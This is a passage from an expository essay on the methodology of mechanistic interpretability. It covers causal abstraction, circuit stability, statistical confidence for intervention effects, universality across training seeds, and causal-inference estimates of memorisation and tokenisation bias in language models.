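An explanation can also be wrong when every variable stands for a single unit and there is no clever map at all. Take a network with two inputs that are always equal in the data, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1):

h1 = x1

h2 = x2

y = h1

The first input determines the output, and the second has no effect on it. A simple model has three variables in a chain, where V = U and W = V. Here U stands for x2, V for h1 and W for y.

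| Input | Intervention | Output y | Prediction W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | h1 set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | h1 set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simple model's predictions are all correct on the original inputs, but in the model x2 causes the output. On the new input (1, 0), it would predict 0, while the network would output 1.

One reply is that every abstraction depends on the inputs one considers. For any network and finite list of inputs, somebody could build a second network that behaves the same on the list but differently on one new input. Testing only the listed inputs could not distinguish the two networks, so it seems unfair to blame the simple model for failing on (1, 0).

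The main complaint is that the simple model is wrong about why the output is 1 on (1, 1). Its failure on the new input (1, 0) follows from that error. Limiting the explanation to inputs where x1 = x2 makes its predictions right, but x2 is still not a cause. Such limits are often sensible, because trained networks do learn mechanisms that work only on typical inputs, and people want to understand those too. Another option is to treat the two inputs as a single variable, which avoids crediting the wrong one because it doesn't credit either input separately.

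The puzzle seems to come more from testing too few interventions than from causal abstraction itself. All the tests in the table intervene on h1, and none changes one input without the other. Setting x2 to 0 while x1 stays at 1 leaves the output at 1, so by Woodward's definition x2 is not a cause of the output. A researcher can run this test even if the pair (1, 0) never occurs in the data. In a large model, the difficulty is noticing that two properties of the texts always occur together, as with the honest texts that were also the formal ones.

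### Ways to narrow the field

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different candidate. Simplicity also depends on what one counts. The lookup table for three digits looks simple if one counts only the algorithm's variables, but enormous if one counts the entries in the map.

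Researchers can measure how much of a score comes from the map by training the same kind of map on a network with random parameters. If the map scores 100 percent there, as in the Pythia experiment, then the same score on the trained network is not evidence of learning. This check borrows from earlier research on probes, where a flexible probe could memorise the labels.

Testing on unseen inputs is a stronger check, since a lookup table has no entries for them. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. But the maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, even in random models, so it matters how the new inputs differ from the old ones. Geiger and colleagues also think the question of which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

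Testing on unseen inputs would not expose every false explanation. The gender direction in the small model above would work just as well for "the king" and "the queen" as for "the man" and "the woman", because it relies on how the model represents gender in general. Ruling out this explanation requires a different test, such as changing the gender unit without changing n and checking whether the verb is affected.

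Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards from the theory of causal abstraction. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's states, and anyone who left out a component would have to show that it makes no causal difference. In the network whose output is the larger of two units, these standards would stop someone from presenting one unit as the whole mechanism. They seem to help much less with unrestricted maps, because whoever fills in the lookup table can also arrange for the leftover parts of the state to have no effect.

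They also mention a proposal by Vilas and colleagues (2024) to borrow a practice from cognitive neuroscience, where researchers trust an explanation more if it passes several unrelated tests. This advice is sound, because the parasite feature passes one kind of swap but fails a test of the gender unit alone. However, more than one explanation may still pass every test.

### Living with several explanations

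Some non-uniqueness is unavoidable and harmless. Under the definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one, so any coarser description that also fits is a second interpretation. Méloux and colleagues see no conflict between descriptions at different levels of detail, so they looked only for rival explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

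They compare the rivals to theories in physics that make the same predictions but describe the world differently, a situation philosophers call underdetermination. Their example is classical mechanics. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x, velocity v and momentum p, physicists can start from either of two quantities:

Lagrangian: L = ½mv² − ½kx²

Hamiltonian: H = p²/2m + ½kx²

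Each has its own rules for deriving the motion, but both give the same acceleration, −kx/m, so no experiment on the spring could favour one over the other. Physicists use whichever makes a problem easier and know how to translate between the two.

Some explanations of networks are related in this way, such as the two XOR formulas that differ only in which value is labeled 0, and the two descriptions of the dormant pathway, one using h2 and h3 and the other using p and q. Nothing in the network could settle which explanation in each pair is right, and for most purposes it doesn't matter.

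Other explanations agree only on the experiments run so far. For example, one hypothesis is that the network adds the first two digits first, and another is that it adds the last two first. If both must use the same plain set of units, they predict different outputs for the swap from (4, 0, 9) into (1, 2, 3). The researcher is in much the same position as the scientist with several graphs for exercise, mood and sleep, but has more experiments to choose from. Calling both situations underdetermination can make this one seem more hopeless than it is.

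A pragmatist may stop once all the surviving explanations support the same predictions and decisions. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. List the candidate models that fit the ordinary data.
2. Find an intervention on which two of them disagree.
3. Run it on the real system and discard every candidate that got it wrong.
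4. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree about every intervention up to a chosen cost, where a larger departure from the ordinary run costs more.

If the list included the true model, every model that remains at the end of the procedure correctly predicts the results of all those interventions, including the ones nobody ran. More than one model may still remain.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried this on networks that read pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But after an edit to a single digit, their answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes 26 percent of the time. Labels based on colour differed from the shape labels equally often. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture to certify what a network was responding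 to.

The guarantee does not hold if the true model is not among the candidates. In some of the tests, a network bypassed a unit that all the candidates relied on, and the procedure could then certify false claims about interventions on that unit with no sign of an error. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69 percent of these false certificates.

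## How far a measured effect holds for one network

Researchers can measure the effect of an intervention on one prompt exactly, but they rarely care about only one prompt. A claim such as "this head helps the model choose the right name" is about all prompts of a certain kind, and often about a range of interventions too. We could check such a claim completely for the network that adds three digits by running all million pairs of base and source inputs. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, so researchers have to run a sample and use it to estimate the effect on the rest.

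All the uncertainty then comes from the choice of sample. Rerunning a network on the same prompt adds no information, so a more precise average requires new prompts or new interventions. A doctor, by contrast, can learn more by measuring the same patient's blood pressure again, because the readings vary.

### Patients and prompts

A drug trial enrols volunteers from a few hospitals, and doctors have to argue that the other patients they hope to treat would respond similarly. A network researcher often creates the population of inputs she studies. She writes a template, such as "When [name] and [name] went to the [place]", and a program fills in the blanks at random. This gives her a random sample of that population, which few trials have, and she can make it as large as her computing budget allows.

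The prompts a researcher generates may not be the population anyone cares about. Suppose a head's effect is 0.9 for half of the ways people might phrase a task and 0.1 for the other half, so that the average is 0.5. A researcher who fills in one template of the first kind 20,000 times will get 0.9, with a tiny margin of error. If she instead used one prompt from each of 100 randomly chosen phrasings, her average would usually be within 0.08 of 0.5. But there is no list of all phrasings to draw from.

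### An average over inputs and interventions

Asiaee therefore asks researchers to state what they are averaging over. His method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, starts from a score Y between 0 and 1 that depends on an input X and an intervention I. The quantity to estimate is

θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from the input distribution and I from the intervention distribution

This is the estimand, the quantity the study sets out to measure. The score might be the fraction of a behaviour that a patch recovers. It might instead be 1 when the network and a simple model agree after a swap and 0 when they disagree; θ is then the interchange intervention accuracy.

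Suppose the researcher draws n pairs of inputs and interventions independently and averages their scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, this average is within ε of θ with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.689. A margin of ±0.05 requires 3.689/0.005, or 738 runs, counting each test as one run. A margin of ±0.01 requires 18,445, because a margin five times smaller requires 25 times as many runs. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the network. The formula holds as long as the draws are random and independent and the scores stay between 0 and 1, and the researcher can guarantee these conditions.

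A researcher needs more runs per component to make claims about many components. If each of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 has a 5 percent chance of error, she should expect about seven wrong intervals. To be 95 percent confident in all 144 intervals at once, she can divide the chance of error allowed for each head by 144, which raises the number of runs per head from 738 to 1,732. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that statisticians develop corrections of this kind for studies that screen thousands of neurons. It adds that researchers have not agreed on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

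### Stopping when the result looks good

The figure of 738 also applies only if the researcher chose it in advance. In practice, researchers look at the results after a hundred runs or so and decide whether to continue. Each look is another chance to stop on a fluke, so with an ordinary 5 percent test, ten looks during the study raise the chance of a false positive to about 19 percent.

Asiaee solves this with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every run. There is a 95 percent probability that every one of these intervals contains θ. The simplest version divides the permitted error of 5 percent among the runs, with 3.0 percentage points for the first interval, 0.76 for the second, 0.34 for the third, and so on. The researcher can stop whenever she likes, but the intervals are wider as a result. After 738 runs the margin is ±0.11, and she needs 4,172 runs to reduce it to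 ±0.05.

A second version is much cheaper when the scores vary little. To test whether θ could be 0.9, imagine starting with $1 and betting on each score at odds that would be fair if θ were 0.9. In a fair game the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty, however long one plays. So if the money does reach $20, we can reject 0.9 with 95 percent confidence. Suppose every score is 1. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each run multiplies the money by

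1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.05

and it passes $20 after 62 runs. Asiaee's program starts with smaller bets and takes 64, while the simpler sequence needs 889 runs to reach the same conclusion.

He also tested the betting intervals under deliberate misuse. In 500 repetitions of an experiment, he checked the result after every 10 runs and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95 percent intervals still contained the right answer in 96.6 percent of the repetitions.

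Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem to cause failures. Suppose an explanation fails only on one type of intervention, which makes up 10 percent of the stated distribution. If a researcher samples this type 37 percent of the time, the raw failure rate will be 37 percent. Multiplying each failure by 0.10/0.37 brings the rate back to 10 percent, so the estimand stays the same. In Asiaee's tests, though, directed sampling was not faster. A version that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 runs to show that a poor explanation was poor, compared with 88 for random sampling, and directed sampling was even slower at confirming good explanations.

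### Swapping a tenth or half of the units

Asiaee applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. He simplified its second hidden layer, which has 512 units, by keeping only some of the units or merging them into fewer. He then selected each retained unit with a fixed probability, replaced the selected units' activations for one image with their values for another, and checked whether the original and simplified networks gave the same answer.

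| How he simplified the layer | Units kept | Agreement with 10% swapped | Agreement with 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the units that vary least | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Removed the units that vary least | 128 | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| Removed the units that vary least | 64 | 0.633 | 0.364 |
| Merged units | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Merged units | 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| Merged units | 64 | 0.929 | 0.462 |
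| Removed units at random | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With 10 percent swaps, he could confirm an agreement of at least 0.90 for every network in the table except the one with 0.633, but with 50 percent swaps he could not confirm it for any. With 128 units, merging is ahead under 10 percent swaps, but under 50 percent swaps the two methods are too close to separate, given the margin of error of ±0.046.

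The two columns measure different things, so neither corrects the other. Suppose an explanation fails only when two particular variables are both swapped. If each is swapped independently with probability p, the explanation is right with probability 1 − p², which is 0.99 for 10 percent swaps and 0.75 for 50 percent. A paper that reports only "99 percent accuracy under interventions" would leave out the swap probability, on which that figure depends. More frequent swaps are a more demanding test, but they also create more mixtures of activations that no image would produce. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions.

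In a second experiment, he patched attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 on sentences about Mary and John like those Li and Janson used. The circuits had 3 to 13 heads, and the average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 runs, the margin was about ±0.07 with the simple sequence and ±0.005 with betting. With betting, he could confirm a recovery of at least 0.95 after 357 runs for the circuit of 13 heads and after 840 for the circuit of 3.

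These margins are small, but they describe only how precisely the score was estimated. A patch that doubles the model's ordinary preference for the right name gets a score of 1, the same as a patch that restores it exactly. The success of the three heads doesn't show that the other ten contribute nothing, because the activations copied into the three may already contain what earlier heads computed. Asiaee acknowledges that his method deals with estimation and cannot show whether researchers chose the right score or the right explanation.

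### Circuits that depend on the sample

Two studies from 2024 had already raised statistical doubts about circuits. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is free of superfluous parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Circuits built into models by hand came close to the ideal, while circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

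Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that a circuit's score could change a lot with seemingly unimportant details of how researchers ablate the rest of the network. For example, in the earlier network with a = x, c = 5 and y = a + c, the output of a circuit containing only a is 5 too low on every input if we replace c with zero, but always correct if we replace c with its average.

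Most circuits also depend on a finite set of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this dependence by calculating the exact effect of each connection in the smallest GPT-2 for each prompt in two common tasks. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect. When they estimated the effects from gradients, using attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

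This variation causes more trouble when a researcher chooses a circuit, because she must either include each connection or leave it out. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.50 and 0.49, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If the effects vary independently, a researcher who averages over 100 prompts will pick the weaker connection about 39 percent of the time, and one who averages over 1,000 prompts will pick it about 19 percent of the time.

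Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. The team used EAP-IG to search for circuits in the smallest GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters each, and changed the prompts in three ways.

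| Change to the prompts | Average overlap between circuits | Inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generating a new set | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did, which seems odd. One reason may be that a resampled set leaves out about 37 percent of the original prompts and repeats others. The averages also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. The rows therefore can't show that wording matters less than sampling.

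The settings of the search mattered even more. On one task, two reasonable settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the same Llama model that shared only 3 connections. Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 20 and 19 percent of inputs. This fits the earlier finding that a network can have many adequate circuits. Méloux and colleagues point out, however, that instability alone does not prove this, since noise could also cause it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled sets. They studied three tasks and one family of search methods, and they gave every connection equal weight, so a circuit with a stable core and a changing fringe would look unstable.

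Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, avoided some of the noise by improving how EAP-IG estimates an effect. Suppose an activation is a = x² and the score is a², so the score rises by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. EAP-IG moves x in equal steps, averages the score's slope with respect to a, which is 2a, and multiplies by the total change in a. This gives 2/3. The new method weights each slope by how far a moved during that step, which gives the correct answer, 1. In tests on four models, the circuits it found on different samples overlapped at least about as much as those found by EAP-IG, and often more.

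Wu and colleagues also explain why a good circuit can have a terrible score on a single prompt. The score is

unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit's output) / (change in the full model's output)|

where 0 is perfect. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. If the changes are 0.8 and 0.5, the score is only 0.375, although the difference is larger. They found that the extreme scores mostly came from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed.

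Rephrasing was a harder problem. When Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each prompt about subject-verb agreement, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. This may be too pessimistic, since circuits with few shared connections can still do the same job, as the study of Pythia models in the previous section found. But the difference between the groups is a good reason not to average over several templates and call the result the circuit for the task.

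### When an effect carries over to new inputs

Even when a circuit is stable and the interval is narrow, the effect may differ on inputs from a different population. In causal inference, this is the problem of transportability. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim formalised it in the 2010s, asking when an effect measured in one population also holds in another, and what one must know about the differences between the two.

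In a simple case, one can correct for the differences. Suppose a drug works better in young people than in old people, and a trial measured both effects. A city with an older population can use the trial's results for each age group and weight them by its own mix of ages. For a network, the same calculation is

effect on new inputs = Σ_z (effect on inputs of type z) × (share of type z among the new inputs)

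If ablating a head lowers a score by 0.8 on short prompts and 0.2 on long ones, the average drop over equal numbers of both is 0.5. For users who write long prompts nine times out of ten, the average drop is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. This reweighting works only if the researcher has tested every type of prompt the users write, and if the effect within each type is the same for the users' prompts as for the test prompts. The intervention must also be the same, since a steering vector that works at one strength may fail at another.

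Networks have one advantage here. Doctors in another city may give the drug differently, whereas the network's parameters are the same for every user. But constant parameters do not guarantee constant effects. Take

a = x

y = relu(a + z)

where z is some other quantity that the network computes from the text. With x = 1 and any z from 0 upwards, ablating a lowers y by exactly 1. A researcher whose prompts all have such values of z would find no variation at all and might think the effect universal. On a text with z = −2, y is 0 with or without a, so the effect disappears. What must stay the same is every other part of the network's state that the effect depends on, and in a large model nobody has a list of those parts.

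The effect can even reverse on a different input. Wu and colleagues describe finding a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one sentence. When they patched it on another sentence, it encouraged singular verbs.

A researcher who has the new inputs can repeat the experiment on them, so she doesn't need a theory of transportability. The theory matters for inputs she cannot obtain yet, such as what people will type after a company releases the model. Joshi and colleagues think it could explain why edits to a model's knowledge often fail on new prompts, but they list as an open question whether anyone can use it to predict where an edit will work before making it.

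### How strongly papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues' survey of 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, described in the first section, gives some idea of how carefully researchers limit their conclusions. A probe, for example, supports only a claim of association, but the survey classifies "the model encodes X" as a counterfactual claim, two levels higher in Pearl's hierarchy.

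Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5 percent) had wording above the level of the method, 76 by one level and 23 by two. The rate was 53 percent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so a shortage of space does not seem to explain the mismatch.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main set of annotations under human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims from fixed instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They had decided beforehand to count a value above 0.6 as substantial agreement.

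| What the models classified | Alpha | Claims on which all seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the method | 0.66 | 70% |
| Level of the wording | 0.56 | 34% |
| Size of the gap | 0.56 | 41% |

The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 percent for one model to 66 percent for another. Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in only 42 percent when it worked from the fixed instructions. The headline figure's confidence interval of 44 to 63 percent accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of annotator, so the figure is much less certain than the interval suggests. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and found 84 percent free of errors. But the models may share biases from similar training data, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.

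The rate also depends on the coding rules. The survey gave a hedged claim such as "may encode" the same level as an unhedged one. Joshi and colleagues calculate that the rate falls to 47 percent if one excuses gaps that rest only on conventional verbs or on the word "the" in "the circuit". They also classify one of the most common verbs inconsistently, since their checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Some one-level gaps may not be gaps, because a researcher who has run an intervention on a particular prompt knows what the network would have output there, though this doesn't support a claim to have found the only circuit.

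In the last item on their checklist, they ask authors to say what a result applies to "and not beyond". Their example is subject-verb agreement in English in the smallest GPT-2, a scope that excludes other languages and tasks and larger models.

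## Claims about other networks and about the effects of training

Joshi and colleagues' example of a careful claim covers only the smallest GPT-2. Researchers usually hope to learn about language models in general, or about how training affects them, and those claims need different experiments.

| Claim | Medical counterpart | What the researcher has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| This network uses these three heads to choose the name | This patient's cough comes from asthma | Runs of one trained network |
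| Networks trained this way tend to use two or three heads | Coughs of this kind usually come from asthma | Training, with different random choices |
| This feature of the training data made the network use them | Smoke in childhood causes asthma | Training, with and without the feature |

Only the claim in the first row benefits fully from quick repetition. Running a trained network on a prompt takes a moment, while training a large one can occupy many chips for weeks. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, put the cost of using 25 random seeds at about $10 million, and the developers trained one copy of each model instead. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the texts.

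A training run is still a computer program, and it repeats one known step:

new parameters = old parameters − η · (slope of the error on the next batch of texts)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Removing one text and rerunning the training program with the same seed would produce the network that would have existed without that text, apart from rounding differences. So in principle Holland's fundamental problem does not arise here either. But retraining a large model for every text is impractical, and an effect found with one seed may not occur with another.

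### The patient and the disease

A doctor can start and stop a drug several times to find out whether it helps one patient, and still not know whether it helps other people with the same disease. Researchers who intervene on one network face the same problem. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that most research on circuits is meant to support conclusions about more than the one network studied. People who find a circuit in GPT-2 want to know which other models have it, but they have no agreed principles for deciding.

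Biologists face a similar problem with model organisms. They study fruit flies to draw conclusions about other fruit flies and, more riskily, about other animals. Flies of one species share most of their genes, so a biologist can look for the same cell in the same place. Two networks may share their code and training data, but the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 5 in one network to do the same job as head 5 in another. It is also unclear which networks would count as one species. As Trott points out, developers train models for particular research or commercial purposes, so the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones.

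Trott suggests five ways in which components of two models might correspond: in what they do, where they are, when they form during training, how they connect to other components, and which region of parameter or activation space they occupy. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, correspond well across models in the first four ways.

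Trott tested two of these correspondences on a simpler component, a head that attends to the previous token, in Pythia models of four sizes with nine seeds each. Such heads appeared in all of the models after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. These figures are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. The heads' positions varied more, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not intervene on them, so the study doesn't show that they have the same function in each model.

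### Fifty training runs

The seeds came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine training runs to the original one at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Nearly all of the 50 runs went through similar phases of training, and models of the same size had similar accuracy.

The individual answers were less consistent. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, models trained from different seeds had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 25 percent, two models give the same answer about 62 percent of the time. Two of the ten models of the largest size also had sudden jumps in error during training and unusual accuracy afterwards. A researcher who trained only one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting one of these.

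Networks with equal accuracy can also have different circuits. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence has contained an odd number of ones so far. All 30 were always right. For each network, they looked for the smallest group of units that carried the answer with an interchange intervention accuracy above 90 percent. This group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

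They also compared GPT-2 with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their seed, on sentences like those about Mary and John. At a threshold of 90 percent, each of the five needed two heads and GPT-2 needed three. At 95 percent, some of the five needed two and others three. In one model, the number of heads rose from two to three and fell back during the second half of training, with no matching change in accuracy. But such counts can exaggerate small differences. If the best pair of heads succeeds 96 percent of the time in one model and 94 percent in another, only the first has a two-head circuit at the 95 percent threshold.

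### When two mechanisms count as the same

Whether a mechanism recurs across networks depends on how closely one describes it. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes adding hours on a clock. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the networks always used the same general algorithm, but networks trained from different seeds represented the numbers differently. Researchers call it weak universality when only the general algorithm recurs, and strong universality when the representations recur too. Barez and colleagues warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete account of one model may not apply to others.

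Zhong and colleagues (2023) seemed to have found a case where even the algorithm differed. Their networks added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 59, as a clock does with 12. Such networks place the numbers around a circle. Depending on the type of attention, Zhong and colleagues reported, a network then used one of two algorithms:

- The Clock algorithm adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 all lead to the same point, at 8 o'clock.
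- The Pizza algorithm treats the two positions as arrows from the centre and adds the arrows. For 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 the result points to 4 o'clock, with lengths of 2 and 1.73, and for 1 + 7 the arrows cancel.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one of the original networks of each type. In both, the first layer's values for one such circle formed a flat disc, the shape that adding arrows would produce. They conclude that the two types use the same algorithm. In a third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, the values formed the surface of a doughnut. Because flattening this surface gives the disc, they count the two shapes as one family, but someone who cares about the exact calculation could reasonably count them as two. Their evidence mostly concerns the shape of the activations, so it leaves open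 whether later layers use the disc in the same way.

Two models may have the same features but store them along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports this for nine Pythia 70M models trained with different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would, but it worked almost as well as on the original model once McCann had rotated the activations to match. Nobody seems to have repeated this on a large model.

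One can also test whether two models share an explanation without knowing what it is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva do this in three steps:

1. Make variants of each model by changing only components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn the activations of one variant into those of another.
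3. Record the share of comparisons, p, in which a variant is closer to another variant of its own model than to a variant of the other model.

If the two models work in the same way, p should be about one half. The score, 1 − |2p − 1|, is 1 when p is exactly one half and 0 when variants of the same model are always closer. On networks built to follow known algorithms, the score averaged 0.43 among four that sort a list and 0.01 between those four and two that count.

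On the task of choosing the right name in a sentence, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that had found one circuit in several GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore study a 160-million-parameter Pythia model in place of a 2.8-billion-parameter one, much as biologists use flies. This is reasonable for this task, but the test requires a known circuit for each model, and finding the large model's circuit is much of the work that studying the small model is meant to avoid. The result also can't explain why the two families have different circuits, because they differ in both training data and design.

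### More prompts do not replace more training runs

To find out what effect a feature of the training data has, researchers have to vary it and train again. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) describes networks trained on documents with different amounts of redundancy, in 25 settings with three seeds each. A score between 0 and 1 measured how the networks responded to an intervention. The score, averaged over seeds, rose from 0.479 at the lowest level of redundancy to 0.962 at the fourth, then fell to 0.879 at the fifth.

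In 13 of the 25 settings, however, the three seeds differed by more than 0.3, and in one by 0.879. The standard error from testing each network on a limited number of cases was only about 0.025. A researcher who used one seed per setting could have measured each network precisely and still drawn the wrong conclusion about redundancy.

With R training runs and n prompts for each, the uncertainty of an average is

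variance = (variance between runs)/R + (variance between prompts)/(R · n)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 between training runs and 0.5 between prompts. One run tested on 10,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.30. Ten runs tested on 100 prompts each give a standard error of 0.10, with a tenth as many prompts in total. Medical trials that assign whole hospitals to a treatment have the same problem, since extra patients in the same hospital add little information.

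Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, save computation by putting ten experiments into one training run. For instance, they added texts about invented people and things to see what the model would learn, and answers to test questions to see how much it would forget. The ten experiments changed 1.8 percent of the training data of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the run reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies.

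Bordt and Pawelczyk's method assumes that its ten experiments do not interfere with one another. That assumption holds automatically when one reruns a trained network, but here all ten experiments change the same parameters. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for interactions by continuing training from existing checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) and found that the interactions were negligible. Their method does not show how the results would vary with the random seed.

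### Texts before and after training

A researcher who cannot retrain a model can sometimes find comparisons within one training run. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a model memorises a text, meaning how much training on the text raises the probability the model later gives it. The missing outcome is the probability the model would have given the text without that training.

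They borrowed difference-in-differences from economics. An economist might compare the change in employment in a region that raised its minimum wage with the change in a region that did not. Lesci and colleagues compare texts used at a certain point in training with texts never used:

effect = (change in score of the trained texts) − (change in score of the unused texts)

The score is the logarithm of the text's probability, and both changes are measured from the checkpoint just before the model trained on the first group. Suppose the score rises from −100 to −80 for the trained texts and from −90 to −85 for the unused ones. The effect is 20 − 5 = 15. Comparing only the final scores would give 5, because the trained texts happened to start 10 lower.

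The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the training step the model's performance would have improved equally on both groups of texts. Random shuffling of the texts makes this plausible. The method also assumes that the training step has no effect before it happens. Near copies of a text earlier in the data would violate this assumption, and Lesci and colleagues used models trained on data with duplicates removed. A remaining difficulty is that training on some texts also improves the model's performance on the unused ones. The subtraction removes this general benefit, so the result measures what is specific to the trained texts.

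They applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 texts not used in training. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation was strongest for the most recent texts. Each estimate is an average over a group of texts in one model. It is not interchangeable with the estimates of earlier researchers, who trained many models with and without a text and averaged over them to measure what an architecture tends to memorise.

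### Words on either side of a cut-off

Language models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model reads it as one token. If not, the model might read it as "he" and "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how much being in the vocabulary changes the probability a model gives to the same letters. Simply comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would not isolate this effect, because the words inside are mostly more common.

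The usual algorithms add tokens one at a time and stop at a number the developer chose in advance, such as 32,000. The 31,990th candidate gets in and the 32,010th does not, though the two are probably very similar. This allows a regression discontinuity design, which economists use, for example, to compare students just above and just below the pass mark for a scholarship:

effect = (average score just inside the cut-off) − (average score just outside)

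The method assumes continuity, meaning that the average score would change smoothly with rank if the cut-off made no difference. This seems plausible, since the developer picks the cut-off without looking at how well a model predicts particular words. Few candidates are right at the cut-off, so Lesci and colleagues fitted a line through those within a window of 5,000. The estimates were unstable for windows below 500 but stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

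In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log probability was −7.72 just inside the cut-off and −10.60 just outside. The difference of 2.88 means that being in the vocabulary made the letters more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. Strictly, these figures apply only to candidates near the cut-off, but Lesci and colleagues take the nearly flat trend on both sides as a sign that they hold more widely.

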